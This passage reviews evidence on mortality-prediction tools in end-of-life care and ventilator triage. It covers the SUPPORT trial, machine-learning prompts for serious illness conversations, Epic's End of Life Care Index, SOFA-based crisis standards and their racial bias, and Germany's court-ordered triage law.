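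### Survival estimates that changed nothing

The SUPPORT study tested whether better forecasts and more help with communication would change how people die in hospital. Connors, Dawson and colleagues published the results in 1995 in *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients*. They first observed 4,301 patients with life-threatening illnesses at five American teaching hospitals. Only 47% of doctors knew when a patient wanted to avoid resuscitation, and 46% of do-not-resuscitate orders were written within two days of death. Families reported that half of the conscious patients who died in hospital had moderate to severe pain at least half the time.

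The researchers then ran a trial with 4,804 further patients, randomising doctors by specialty group. The intervention group had 2,652 patients and the control group had 2,152. Doctors in the intervention group received each patient's estimated probability of survival for every day up to six months, along with forecasts of disability and of the outcome of resuscitation. The survival estimates came from a 180-day model that Knaus, Harrell and colleagues developed for the study and described in *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model* (1995). A specially trained nurse also asked patients and families about their wishes and relayed their answers to the doctors.

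The intervention had no measurable effect. Resuscitation was discussed with a doctor by 40% of patients in the intervention group and 37% in the control group. The timing of do-not-resuscitate orders and the number of days spent in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death hardly differed between the groups (adjusted ratios of 1.02 and 0.97, where 1 means no difference). Reported pain was, if anything, slightly worse with the intervention. Doctors' knowledge of their patients' wishes came closest to improving, with a ratio of 1.22, but the confidence interval ran from 0.99 to 1.49.

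*Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* lists eleven possible explanations, including that doctors too readily ignored the nurses, that the intervention was "too polite" and that usual care had no serious flaws to correct. The last is hard to reconcile with the pain and the late orders that Connors and colleagues had observed. *Time-Limited Trials Among Critically Ill Patients With Advanced Medical Illnesses* gives a more plausible explanation, that the study did too little to change doctors' habits. Most intensive care units continue aggressive treatment by default, often without reconsidering it, and a survival estimate does not change that default.

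### Prompts in cancer clinics

The trial by Manz and colleagues combined predictions with techniques from behavioural economics for changing habits. It covered 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine cancer clinics of the University of Pennsylvania's health system in 2019. A machine-learning model used health records to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. The clinics started the intervention at different times, in random order, until all had it. Clinicians had already trained in holding "serious illness conversations", and for about a year they had received weekly emails comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues'.

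The intervention replaced these emails with a version that linked to a list of up to six of the clinician's patients with appointments the following week. The list showed those with the highest predicted risk of death, provided that it was at least 10%. On the morning of each appointment, the clinician received a text message suggesting a conversation, unless they had opted out. After 16 weeks, clinicians had documented conversations in 15.2% of encounters with high-risk patients, compared with 3.6% under usual care.

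In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) followed the clinics for 40 weeks and also looked at end-of-life care.

| | Usual care | With prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations, encounters with high-risk patients | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Conversations, encounters with other patients | 0.9% | 3.0% |
| Patients who died and had had a conversation | 19.5% | 31.4% |
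| Chemotherapy or immunotherapy in the last 14 days of life | 10.4% | 7.5% |
| Intensive care in the last 30 days of life | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Death in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Enrolment in hospice before death | 59.6% | 60.6% |

The increase in conversations was large and lasted for months, although more than two-thirds of the patients who died still had no recorded conversation. The evidence on late chemotherapy is weaker. The raw odds of receiving it fell by about 30%, but the published estimate, adjusted for clinic and time period, is a 75% fall. Every clinic had the prompts from week 17 onwards, so later patients had no comparison group from the same months, and the result depends heavily on how the analysis accounts for changes over time. The other measures of care near death did not change significantly.

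The researchers also counted notes rather than conversations. *Time of Clinic Appointment and Serious Illness Communication in Oncology*, a later analysis of the same trial, used documentation as a substitute because nobody had recorded what was said. A trial at Duke University suggests that extra notes may not mean extra conversations. In *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*, Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 hospital doctors, half of whom received an email and a page when a model put one of their patients at high risk of death. The notified doctors documented conversations with 34.7% of their high-risk patients, compared with 19.6% for the control group. When the researchers counted notes by any clinician, the difference shrank to 52.8% against 42.8% and was no longer statistically significant. Some of the extra notes may therefore have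 recorded conversations that a colleague would otherwise have had.

### Predicting death or predicting need

The Pennsylvania clinics received the predictions and the reminders together, so the trial cannot show how much the predictions contributed. A reminder for every patient with advanced cancer might have worked just as well.

*Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in Tennessee of an algorithm that scored patients with advanced lung and digestive cancers on risk factors from national palliative care guidelines, rather than predicting death. Palliative care relieves symptoms and supports patients alongside or instead of treatment for the disease. At seven of 15 clinics, the oncologist received a message that the patient would be offered a palliative care visit unless the oncologist objected within 48 hours and gave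 a reason. A nurse then phoned the patient. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of the 296 patients at these clinics had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3% of the 266 at the other clinics.

Among patients who died, 6.5% in the intervention group received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% in the control group. Only 20 patients across both groups received such treatment, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Quality of life and patients' sense of being heard did not improve, but only about half of those who had answered the first survey answered a later one.

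Mayo Clinic has taken the same approach, with a tool that uses more than 300 variables, including pain scores and medications, to look for unmet needs in hospital patients. CAPC's *How Mayo Clinic adopted an innovative AI tool for palliative care utilization* reports a 44% increase in timely consultations in a clinical trial. *Automated EHR alerts strengthen palliative care access*, a summary of a 2026 review of such systems, describes the same pattern across studies, with clear effects on consultations and documentation but weaker effects on hospice use, intensive care and families' distress.

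Untreated pain is a reason to call in a specialist whether the patient has three months or ten years to live. A mortality prediction is more useful for deciding whom to ask first about resuscitation or chemotherapy near the end of life, since those questions become urgent as death approaches.

### Scores built into hospital records

Many hospitals' record systems come with a mortality model, so they do not need to build one. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offers an End of Life Care Index that uses demographic data, diagnoses, laboratory results and medications to score adult patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of dying within a year. Doctors can add the score as a column to their patient lists. *Absence of Medical Record Documentation of Advance Care Planning Status* describes a Pennsylvania hospital network where a score of 30 or more triggered an alert in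 the emergency department.

Independent tests have found the index less accurate than Epic reported. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled three studies with 217,885 patients and found an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.89 in Epic's own tests. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 among people aged 65 and over to 0.71 among cancer patients in hospital. A likely reason for the poor results in cancer, given by Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran (2025) in *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model*, is that the index leaves out cancer stage because hospitals do not reliably record it in a form the model can use.

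In a test on 1,283 patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, the index reached an AUROC of 0.73 and a model built for cancer patients reached 0.82. The index rated 484 patients as high risk, of whom 186 (38%) died within a year. The paper reports a death rate of 65% when the cancer model marks the same number of patients, but that would mean about 315 deaths, and only 297 of the 1,283 patients died. The model's reported sensitivity of 75% implies about 223 deaths, or 46%. The model still did better than the index, but by a smaller margin than the 65% figure implies.

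### What an error costs

These models would be far too inaccurate to justify stopping treatment. In the Pennsylvania trial, Manz and colleagues report that 1,417 of 20,506 patients had died by the end of follow-up. The model had marked 795 of them as high risk, a sensitivity of 56%. It had also marked 1,466 of the 19,089 who were still alive, for a specificity of 92%. Per 1,000 patients, the model marked about 39 who died and 71 who were still alive, and missed about 30 who died.

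| | Patients | If a mark prompts a conversation | If a mark stops treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, died | 39 | The conversation comes in time | Death may come sooner, perhaps with less suffering |
| Marked, lived | 71 | The conversation comes early | The patient may die for lack of treatment |
| Not marked, died | 30 | The doctor gets no reminder | Treatment continues, perhaps against the patient's wishes |
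| Not marked, lived | 860 | Nothing changes | Nothing changes |

If doctors spoke to every marked patient, they would hold 110 conversations, 71 of them early. Another 30 patients would die without the model having prompted a conversation. The 71 early conversations would take time and could cause distress, but they would not be wasted. Manz and colleagues consider such conversations appropriate at any stage of cancer and cite an earlier trial in which a conversation guide reduced patients' anxiety and depression. The 30 missed patients would be no worse off than without the model, unless doctors took the absence of a mark as reassurance. In Pennsylvania, however, conversations with unmarked patients became more common.

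If doctors instead stopped treating all marked patients, for every 1,000 people they would withdraw care from 71 who would otherwise have lived, or about two-thirds of those marked. The Riyadh program's worst recorded rate was about 9%.

The threshold for prompting a conversation allows far more errors than the threshold for stopping treatment. By choosing a 10% risk as the cut-off, the Pennsylvania researchers accepted up to nine early conversations for each one that came in time. The 3% limit in the definition of futility allows only about one wrongly stopped treatment for every 32 correctly stopped. Among high-risk encounters with prompts, the median predicted risk was 36%, and three-quarters had a predicted risk of 56% or less, so very few came close to the 97% that stopping treatment would require.

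Raising the threshold reduces false predictions of death, but it also misses more of the people who will die. Patel and colleagues report the Epic index's results for people aged 65 and over, 2.7% of whom died within a year. Out of 1,000 such people, a cut-off of 15 marks about 15 of the 27 who will die, along with 117 who will live. A cut-off of 45 marks only six of those who will die, along with about 19 who will live, so about three-quarters of the people it marks still survive the year.

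Conversations also leave room to correct mistakes. Patients can ask for every available treatment, and as long as treatment continues, the prediction does not become self-fulfilling.

### When a prompt becomes a verdict

These advantages depend on the prediction leading only to a conversation. Mokhtari-Dizaji's *Forecasting Mortality* cites an interview study in which an emergency doctor worried that clinicians would read a prediction "as giving the patient a death sentence". A doctor who opens the chart for another reason may see the score and treat the patient less actively, even if no conversation has taken place.

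The Pennsylvania researchers reduced this risk by describing the patients on their list as people "who may benefit from" a conversation, which directs the doctor to an action instead of a forecast. The risk is harder to control when doctors see a score. Epic does not intend its index as a calibrated probability, but a score of 45 out of 100 looks like a 45% risk of death. In the population Epic used to develop the index, about 25% of people who scored 45 or more died within a year, compared with 38% at Stanford. IMPACT Collaboratory's *Career Development Awardee Frechman explores Epic End of Life Care Index* (2025) recommends recalibrating the index locally to give a direct estimate of prognosis. That would bring the score closer to patients' actual risk, but it would not stop doctors from giving it too much weight.

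Patients often do not know that a model has assessed them. Ethics boards waived informed consent in the Pennsylvania and Tennessee trials because they considered the risk minimal, and the Pennsylvania prompts went only to clinicians. Clinicians in the Pennsylvania trial documented no conversation in more than 85% of encounters with high-risk patients, so many of these patients probably never learned that the model had flagged them. At Stanford, one hospital service shares its 12-month forecasts with the entire clinical team, according to *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*.

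A patient whose doctor starts a conversation because of a model can reasonably expect to be told so, and to hear the estimate if they want it. Defenders of withholding scores can reply that sending them to everyone would give frightening and often wrong forecasts to people who never asked for them. Family medicine residents interviewed for *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation* pointed out that patients differ in how much they want to know. This is a good reason for a doctor to ask before giving a number, but not for concealing that a forecast exists. *Behavioral economic implementation strategies to improve serious illness communication* describes a later trial, planned by researchers in Pennsylvania, that would also send prompts to patients, so they could at least raise the subject themselves.

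The most serious objection is that prompts to talk may become pressure to limit care. Less chemotherapy near death and more hospice use count as success in these studies, and both also save money. The health system Mass General Brigham estimated that raising the hospice referral rate at Newton-Wellesley Hospital in Massachusetts from 3.7% to 4.2% would add 15 referrals a year and save $411,825, or about $27,000 per referral (Fierce Healthcare, *Mass General Brigham pilot AI helped optimize palliative care utilization*). A hospital that sets such a target has a financial interest in what the patient decides.

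In its defence, the health system argues that timely end-of-life care benefits patients and that its referral rate was slightly below the national median. National quality guidelines also count cancer treatment in the last two weeks of life as a sign of poor care. The trials have found little sign of harm so far. In Tennessee, 31.1% of patients in the intervention group died within 24 weeks, compared with 32.7% in the control group, and survival did not differ. *Machine Learning for Targeted ACP in Cancer Patients* (2024), a study on a cancer ward at Duke, found many more documented conversations but no change in resuscitation orders, intensive care admissions or deaths. These results should reassure critics, but they also show little benefit from the prompts.

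Drift would also be hard to see if it affected some groups more than others. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that the intensity of treatment near death differs by race, so a model that wrongly marks patients of one race more often could widen the gap. In Pennsylvania, conversations with patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, rose from 0.9% to 5.2% of encounters. Manz and colleagues suggest that the prompts may have corrected clinicians' earlier neglect of these patients, but the same figures would fit a policy that steered poorer patients towards cheaper care. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing what patients asked for with the treatment they received, which neither the Pennsylvania nor the Tennessee trial measured.

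## Ventilator triage by organ-failure score in the United States

In the spring of 2020, hospitals in New York City feared that they would soon have more COVID-19 patients than ventilators. American states and hospitals had plans, known as crisis standards of care, for such shortages. According to Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, once patients overwhelm intensive care, all of these plans replace the usual rule of first come, first served with priority for those most likely to survive. Most plans estimated survival with the SOFA score. ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation* mentions a survey from August 2020 in which 20 of 26 triage policies used some form of it.

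SOFA stands for Sequential Organ Failure Assessment. Doctors score each of six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure), so the total runs from 0 to 24. The score was designed in the 1990s to track patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It does not give a probability of survival. The triage plans were based on the assumption that patients with lower scores were more likely to live.

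### From six organs to a place in the queue

A hypothetical 58-year-old bus driver has COVID-19 pneumonia and needs a ventilator. She has moderately severe chronic lung disease and long-standing kidney disease, but needs neither oxygen at home nor dialysis.

| Organ system | Measurement | Her result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen in the blood relative to oxygen in the air supplied | 150, with breathing support | 3 |
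| Circulation | Mean blood pressure, or drugs needed to maintain it | 65 mmHg, no drugs | 1 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine in the blood | 2.4 mg/dl | 2 |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale | 14 of 15, slightly confused | 1 |
| Liver | Bilirubin in the blood | 0.8 mg/dl | 0 |
| Blood clotting | Platelet count | 180,000 per microlitre | 0 |
| Total | | | 7 |

Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. A patient whose creatinine has been at 2.4 mg/dL for years gets the same two points on the organ-failure score as a patient with the same level whose kidneys began to fail yesterday.

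A University of Pittsburgh policy, which the physicians White and Lo published early in the pandemic, converted the SOFA score into priority points. A score below 6 counted as one point, 6 to 8 as two, 9 to 11 as three, and 12 or more as four. Major chronic illnesses added two points, and illnesses likely to cause death within a year added four. Patients with a total of 1 to 3 had the highest priority, those with 4 or 5 intermediate priority, and those with 6 to 8 the lowest. If there were not enough ventilators for a whole group, younger age bands went first, and a lottery decided within each band. The bus driver gets two points for her SOFA score and two for her lung disease, which puts her in the intermediate group. Without the creatinine points, her SOFA score would be 5 and her total 3, which would put her in the highest-priority group.

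Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, set out the rules of several other published protocols, which treat the same patient differently.

| Protocol | SOFA score of 7 | Her lung disease | Her priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh, 2020 | 2 points | 2 points | Intermediate |
| University of California, 2020 | 2 points | 2 points | Intermediate |
| Maryland, 2019 | 1 point | No points unless far more severe | Highest |
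| New York, 2015 | Not in any band | Ignored | Highest, if 7 counts as low |

The published New York guideline mistakenly left out a score of 7. It had one band for scores below 7 and another for 8 to 11, so researchers who tested it had to decide where 7 belonged.

Under the New York guideline, a triage team would reassess patients on ventilators after two days, after five days and every two days from then on. A patient whose score had not improved enough could drop to the lowest priority group and lose the ventilator to someone newly admitted. The Maryland protocol added a point if a patient's score had worsened since the last assessment, or had not changed by the fifth day.

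The University of Pittsburgh's revised policy, *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), excludes the patient's own doctors from triage decisions. A triage officer, usually a specialist in critical care or emergency medicine, calculates the priority score, ideally within 90 minutes. At least twice a day, hospital leaders decide which scores qualify for treatment, depending on how many ventilators are free. A family can appeal against an initial refusal only by claiming that the triage team made an error in the calculation or the tie-breaker, and the same team reviews the claim. Appeals against losing a ventilator go to an independent committee, which cannot consider objections to the policy itself. The officer has to judge whether another illness will probably be fatal within a year but otherwise has little power to depart from the score, so the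 initial decision is close to automated.

### One recorded case

Hospitals rarely used these rules. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports one case of ventilator rationing in the city during the spring 2020 surge, and it followed the state guideline. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) covers 22 hospitals in the Chicago and St. Louis areas between March 2020 and March 2022. Some had to add intensive care beds, but none activated crisis standards or ran out of ventilators. Doctors elsewhere may have rationed informally, for example by not offering ventilation to patients with a poor outlook, which a search for formal triage decisions would miss.

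Nearly everyone who needed a ventilator received one, so researchers can check what happened to the patients whom the rules would have turned away. As in the early tests of the Riyadh program, the predictions could not be self-fulfilling. The studies below apply the rules to past hospital records.

### How well the score predicts death

Among ventilated COVID-19 patients, the SOFA score was only slightly better than chance at ranking those who died above those who lived. Healio's *SOFA score inadequate for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021) describes a study by Raschke and colleagues in which the score's AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.66 for age alone. Nearly 60% of the patients died or went to hospice care. The score may have done badly because most patients had similar points for several organs. About 84% had three or four points for the lungs, as expected in ventilated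 patients, and at least 94% had no more than one point for each of circulation, clotting and the liver. Half of all patients had totals between 4 and 8, with a median of 6, so Pittsburgh's first cut-off fell in the middle of the distribution.

Jezmir and colleagues also found that the raw SOFA score and the bands used in triage discriminated only modestly between patients who died and those who survived, among 2,272 ventilated COVID-19 patients. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* reports an AUROC of 0.795 for age, significantly higher than for SOFA, in a wider group of 2,648 adults with COVID-19 at one health system.

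Hermsen and colleagues tested whether adding age to the SOFA score would improve predictions of death. They used data from 7,660 critically ill patients, 90% of whom had COVID-19, and calculated the SOFA score from the 48 hours before life support began. They built their models on data from the Chicago hospitals and tested them on data from the St. Louis ones. In St. Louis, the AUROC was 0.54 for the SOFA score, 0.51 for the New York bands and 0.62 for SOFA combined with age, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Each additional decade of age raised the risk of death as much as 2.6 SOFA points did.

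Because the SOFA score leaves out age, a triage team relying on it would also have underestimated the youngest patients' chances of survival and overestimated those of the oldest. Patients under 40 had a predicted death rate of 13%, but only 5% died. Among patients over 80, the predicted rate was 14%, but 31% died.

The rules also conflicted. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* (Wunsch, Hill and colleagues, 2020) applied the New York guideline and the original Pittsburgh policy to 40,439 pre-pandemic intensive care admissions involving a ventilator.

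| | New York | Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions in the lowest priority group | 3,612 (8.9%) | 1,738 (4.3%) |
| Survived to leave hospital, lowest group | 38.6% | 56.2% |
| Share of all ventilator hours used by the lowest group | 10.5% | 5.0% |

Only 655 admissions were in the lowest-priority group under both the New York and Pittsburgh guidelines. About 40% of those New York would have put last would have had the highest priority in Pittsburgh. Some disagreement is reasonable, because New York aimed to save patients from the immediate illness while Pittsburgh also considered how long they would live afterwards. But a rule for identifying patients unlikely to benefit does poorly if more than half of the patients it identifies leave hospital alive. Refusing treatment to everyone in the lowest group would have freed few ventilators, so in a serious shortage hospitals would have had to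 turn away patients with better prospects as well.

A patient's score could also depend on when blood was tested. When Wunsch and colleagues used the worst measurements of the day instead of the first, 60% of patients got a different score, and 19% moved by two points or more. Missing tests made some patients appear healthier than they were. Like other researchers, Walsh and colleagues counted missing values as normal in their 2023 study, since a triage team in a hurry would probably do the same. Of the patients whom the New York rule put in the top group when they first needed a ventilator, 31% lacked values for three or more of the score's six components. Only 20% of these patients survived, about the same as in the lowest group.

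### Race and creatinine

Miller and colleagues tested whether Black and White patients with the same SOFA score were equally likely to die, using records of 111,885 hospital stays involving 233 American intensive care units in 2014 and 2015. In the highest priority group under the Pittsburgh bands, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of White patients. Among patients in the same hospital, the odds of death were 35% lower for Black patients than for White patients in the highest priority group and 22% lower in the lowest. The score therefore overstated Black patients' risk, which in a shortage would have given some of them lower priority than White patients who were more likely to die.

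The kidney component was largely responsible. With equal kidney points, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than White patients. The lung, liver, circulation and brain components showed no significant difference, and with equal clotting points, Black patients had slightly higher odds of death. Miller and colleagues note that Black patients have higher creatinine levels on average than White patients with the same kidney function. In the study, 20% of Black patients also had chronic kidney disease, compared with 12% of White patients. Many Black patients probably gained points for a long-standing condition that had little bearing on whether they would survive the current illness.

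Age was another reason. The Black patients were on average almost eight years younger, and the score does not include age. After Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses and diagnosis, the difference in survival was smaller but did not disappear. Hermsen and colleagues likewise found that predictions for Black patients improved when age was added but still overstated their risk of death.

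In a study of 27 hospitals, Ashana and colleagues estimated that triage by SOFA would wrongly keep 9.4% of Black patients out of the top priority group. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, a study of 2,320 patients at the five hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System, found that Black patients had higher odds than White patients of scoring 6 or more, which adds a penalty point under the Pittsburgh policy. Switching to another established intensive care score would not necessarily help. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* compared SOFA with two alternatives, APACHE IVa and OASIS, and found that all three predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group, especially among Black and Hispanic patients.

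The direction of the racial effect can vary between hospital systems, however. *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) used records from 3,707 admissions to hospitals around Rochester, New York, between 2020 and 2021, and found that White patients had higher SOFA scores. In a shortage with one ventilator for every two patients, ranking by SOFA would have given ventilators to 52% of Black patients, 55% of Hispanic patients and 50% of White patients. Herington and colleagues suspect that many of the poorer Black and Hispanic patients had gone to the area's other large hospital system. A state that adopts a single rule would therefore have to check its racial effects hospital by hospital.

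### Lotteries, age and arrival order

Defenders of triage scores point out that hospitals have to choose among patients somehow. Lotteries and arrival order do not account for who is likely to live. Arrival order can also disadvantage people who have trouble reaching a hospital or who distrust doctors, as Walsh and colleagues note in their 2026 paper. Bedside judgement varies from doctor to doctor and may be biased. A published score is at least consistent and open to inspection, and it spares the patient's own doctor the decision.

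Herington and colleagues tested part of this argument by simulating a moderate shortage. They repeatedly drew patients from the Rochester records, matched them in pairs and gave one ventilator to each pair. Each rule determined which patient received it, and a lottery broke ties. The researchers used the actual outcomes of patients who got the ventilator and assumed that the others died. The results per 1,000 patients were as follows.

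| Rule | Survivors | More than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 363 | |
| New York SOFA bands | 376 | 13 |
| Colorado: SOFA bands plus other illnesses | 378 | 15 |
| Exact SOFA score | 380 | 17 |
| SOFA bands plus other illnesses, then age | 381 | 18 |
| Age, in ten-year bands | 392 | 29 |

Every rule saved more lives than a lottery, which supports the defenders, but the gains from SOFA were small. In reality, 73% of these patients survived. A perfect forecast would save one patient in every pair except those in which both would have died anyway, leaving about 462 survivors, 99 more than the lottery. The New York bands achieved 13% of that possible gain, and age achieved 29%. The bands did badly because 86% of the patients scored 7 or less, which put them in the same band. In about three-quarters of pairs, both patients would have been in that band, and the New York rule would have chosen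 between them by lottery.

The simulation also complicates the argument about race. Compared with a lottery, the New York bands helped each group by a similar amount, saving 17 more Black patients, 10 more Hispanic patients and 14 more White patients per 1,000 in each group. Age bands saved 100 more Black patients, 143 more Hispanic patients and 4 more White patients, because the Black and Hispanic patients were younger. Choosing the New York bands for the sake of equality would therefore have let many more Black and Hispanic patients die while saving few more White patients, which Herington and colleagues call "levelling down". Age bands also saved far more years of life than the New York rule (3,408 compared with 416 per 1,000 patients), so hospitals would not have had to choose between saving more lives and saving more years.

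The size of these gains depends on how severe the shortage is. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, age bands saved only 6 more lives per 1,000 than a lottery, and differences among the SOFA-based rules were too small to be reliable. The figures also depend on the assumption that everyone without a ventilator dies. If some would have recovered with other treatment, survival on a ventilator overstates the benefit of ventilation.

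The New York guideline performed worst at reassessment, which Herington and colleagues did not simulate. In a 2023 study, Walsh and colleagues simulated its use in a New York City hospital system during the 2020 surge, with rationing starting once patients were using 95% of the system's pre-pandemic ventilators. The crisis lasted 15 days and involved 674 patients. On average, the guideline left about 164 of them without a ventilator, including 154 who had theirs taken away. The busiest day required 29 such decisions.

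In fact, all these patients kept their ventilators, and about 71 of the 154 survived. Of the 154 newly intubated patients who would have received the ventilators instead, about 53 survived. Moving the ventilators would therefore have meant a net loss of about 18 lives. The difference in survival between the two groups could be due to chance (P = 0.06).

The reason is how the rule treated slow recoveries. Patients who had been on a ventilator for a week or more could fall into the lowest group if their score was between 8 and 11, or if it was below 7 but had stopped improving. These patients made up 45.5% of those selected to lose out, and 61% of them had survived. Ventilated COVID-19 patients in this hospital system typically needed a ventilator for 12 days, and a quarter needed one for 25 days or more, so a lack of improvement after a week was often a normal part of recovery.

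Walsh and colleagues then changed the rule to divide the lowest-priority group by current SOFA score, so that the sickest patients would lose their ventilators before those whose scores had merely stalled. Of the patients who would have lost out under the new rule, 25% actually survived, compared with 44% under the original. The score was therefore somewhat useful for reassessment, and much of the harm came from how the guideline used it. However, the researchers designed and tested the new rule on the same patients, so it may work less well elsewhere.

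The 2023 result gives some support to arrival order, which never takes a ventilator from someone already using it. But the result is not conclusive, because a patient who stays on a ventilator for 25 days may block treatment for two or three others, each with a reasonable chance of survival. A full comparison has to track every ventilator day by day. Walsh and colleagues built such a simulation for their 2026 paper. It runs eight strategies, including a lottery and arrival order, 10,000 times each on the records of 2,365 patients, but they have not yet published the results.

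None of these simulations includes bedside judgement. The specialists in Pittsburgh who reviewed deaths after cardiac arrest often disagreed about the same patient, which supports the case for a written rule. But the bus driver's example shows that even when a hospital applies its written rule consistently, the same patient can get a different result across the state border. On present evidence, the defenders are right that allocating ventilators by forecast can save more lives than allocating them by chance, though their case for using the SOFA score to make the forecast is weaker.

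### Revised policies and newer scores

Many states removed age from their triage rules or reduced its role, even though these results seem to support including it. Hermsen and colleagues trace this to 2020 guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights, which warned against denying care based on judgements of a person's worth because of age or disability. They argue that the guidance was not binding and that American law is more permissive about using age than race, sex or disability, particularly where age stands in for something that doctors cannot measure directly. No court has settled the question. Several states revised their protocols again after the office updated its guidance in 2022.

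The University of Pittsburgh revised its policy in April 2021 and stopped recommending the SOFA score, citing the score's poor accuracy in COVID-19 and its bias against Black patients. The university instead suggested the Laboratory-based Acute Physiology Score (LAPS2) or another measure of the risk of dying in hospital. A risk below 25% counts as one point, 25% to 49% as two, 50% to 75% as three, and above 75% as four.

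Other illnesses now add four points, and only if doctors expect the patient to die from them within a year. The policy does not list these illnesses, because disability-rights experts had warned that teams would apply a list without looking at the individual. Differences in life expectancy beyond one year do not count, so being likely to live for three years rather than thirty does not lower a patient's priority.

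The policy deducts a point for each of two reasons unrelated to prognosis. Frontline essential workers get a deduction in return for the risks they take, and residents of highly disadvantaged neighbourhoods get one to offset the effect of poverty on health. Younger patients still get priority in a tie. If the bus driver's risk of dying in hospital is 30%, she has two points, and her lung disease adds none. Her job, which the policy names as an example of essential work, lowers her total to one and moves her from the intermediate group to the highest-priority group.

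Basing points on a percentage makes the policy easier to understand but more dependent on calibration. About 73% of ventilated patients survived in Rochester, compared with about 41% in the New York City hospital system during its crisis. A model calibrated in normal times could therefore underestimate the risk of death during a surge, when hospitals need the model, and place too many patients in the top group. The ranking would then depend more on the deductions and on age.

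In October 2025, researchers published an updated SOFA score, SOFA-2, in the medical journal *JAMA*, with rules covering newer treatments such as machines that support the heart and lungs. Like the original, it primarily describes organ failure and is not intended to compete with models that predict death. *Resolving Prognostic Heterogeneity Among Patients with Identical Illness Severity Scores in Sepsis* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SOFA-2's developers ask for validation before anyone uses it for triage.

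Zhu and colleagues found that routine measurements can help predict which sepsis patients will die in hospital or be discharged to hospice, even among patients with the same SOFA-2 score. They trained 20 neural networks to predict these outcomes from 43 measurements, then averaged the results into an index. They developed the index with patients at a Boston hospital and tested it on other patients there and at hospital systems in Georgia and Pennsylvania. The tests compared pairs of patients with the same SOFA-2 score, only one of whom had died or gone to hospice. The index gave that patient the higher risk in 71% to 79% of pairs. SOFA-2 combined with age did so in at most 65%, and SOFA-2 alone does no better than chance (50%) on such pairs. Some patients with low SOFA-2 scores were at higher risk than others with high scores. In Boston, 17% of patients with a score of 3 whom the index placed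 in its highest-risk third died or went to hospice, compared with 8.5% of patients with a score of 11 in the lowest-risk third.

The researchers then simulated the original Pittsburgh bands, leaving out the points for other illnesses, in a shortage where about 80% of patients could receive critical care. A version of the index that ignored age, sex and weight denied care to 15.5 fewer eventual survivors per 1,000 patients than SOFA-2 did, and it denied care to fewer survivors at all three hospital systems. The SOFA-2 rule turned away 13 more Black than White survivors per 1,000 patients in each group, and the index turned away 4 more. In Boston alone, the racial gap appeared larger with the index, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm this.

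Using the index would make a hospital's triage decisions less stable and much harder to explain to families. From one hour to the next, the decision switched for about 3% to 4% of patients with the index, compared with about 0.5% with SOFA-2. Averaging the index over three hours roughly halved its rate of switching. Anyone can add up the bus driver's seven points and see that two came from her kidneys, but the index can't be broken down this way because it is the average of 20 neural networks. Hermsen and colleagues doubt that public health agencies will adopt such models for triage until the public understands and trusts them more.

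## The German triage law and the argument over ranking patients

Germany wrote its triage criterion into a statute, which lasted less than three years, whereas most American triage rules were guidance that hospitals could apply or revise. When the pandemic began, German doctors had only the recommendations of the intensive care association DIVI, first published in March 2020. These prioritized patients by their chance of surviving the acute illness with intensive care, and treated frailty and serious additional illnesses as signs of poor prospects. Nine people with disabilities or chronic illnesses complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. They feared that doctors would count their impairments against them and argued that parliament had a duty to prevent this.

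### Two rulings and the law between them

The court agreed in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (December 2021). Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, forbids disadvantaging anyone because of a disability. The judges held that this ban requires parliament to legislate when people's lives are at risk and they cannot protect themselves.

The judges accepted the chance of surviving the acute illness as a criterion because it involves no judgement about the worth of a life. They rejected long-term survival because it would regularly disadvantage people whose disability shortens their life expectancy, or whose doctors wrongly assume it does, and would shift the aim from the patient's survival to "maximising human lifespans as such". DIVI's recommendations did not rule out this criterion clearly enough. They also referred to a frailty scale designed for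 other purposes. Someone who needs help with washing and dressing may look frail on such a scale, whatever their chance of surviving pneumonia.

Parliament could choose the remedy. The court's press release, *The legislator must take effective measures* (2021), mentions legal criteria, decisions by several people, written records and better training as options.

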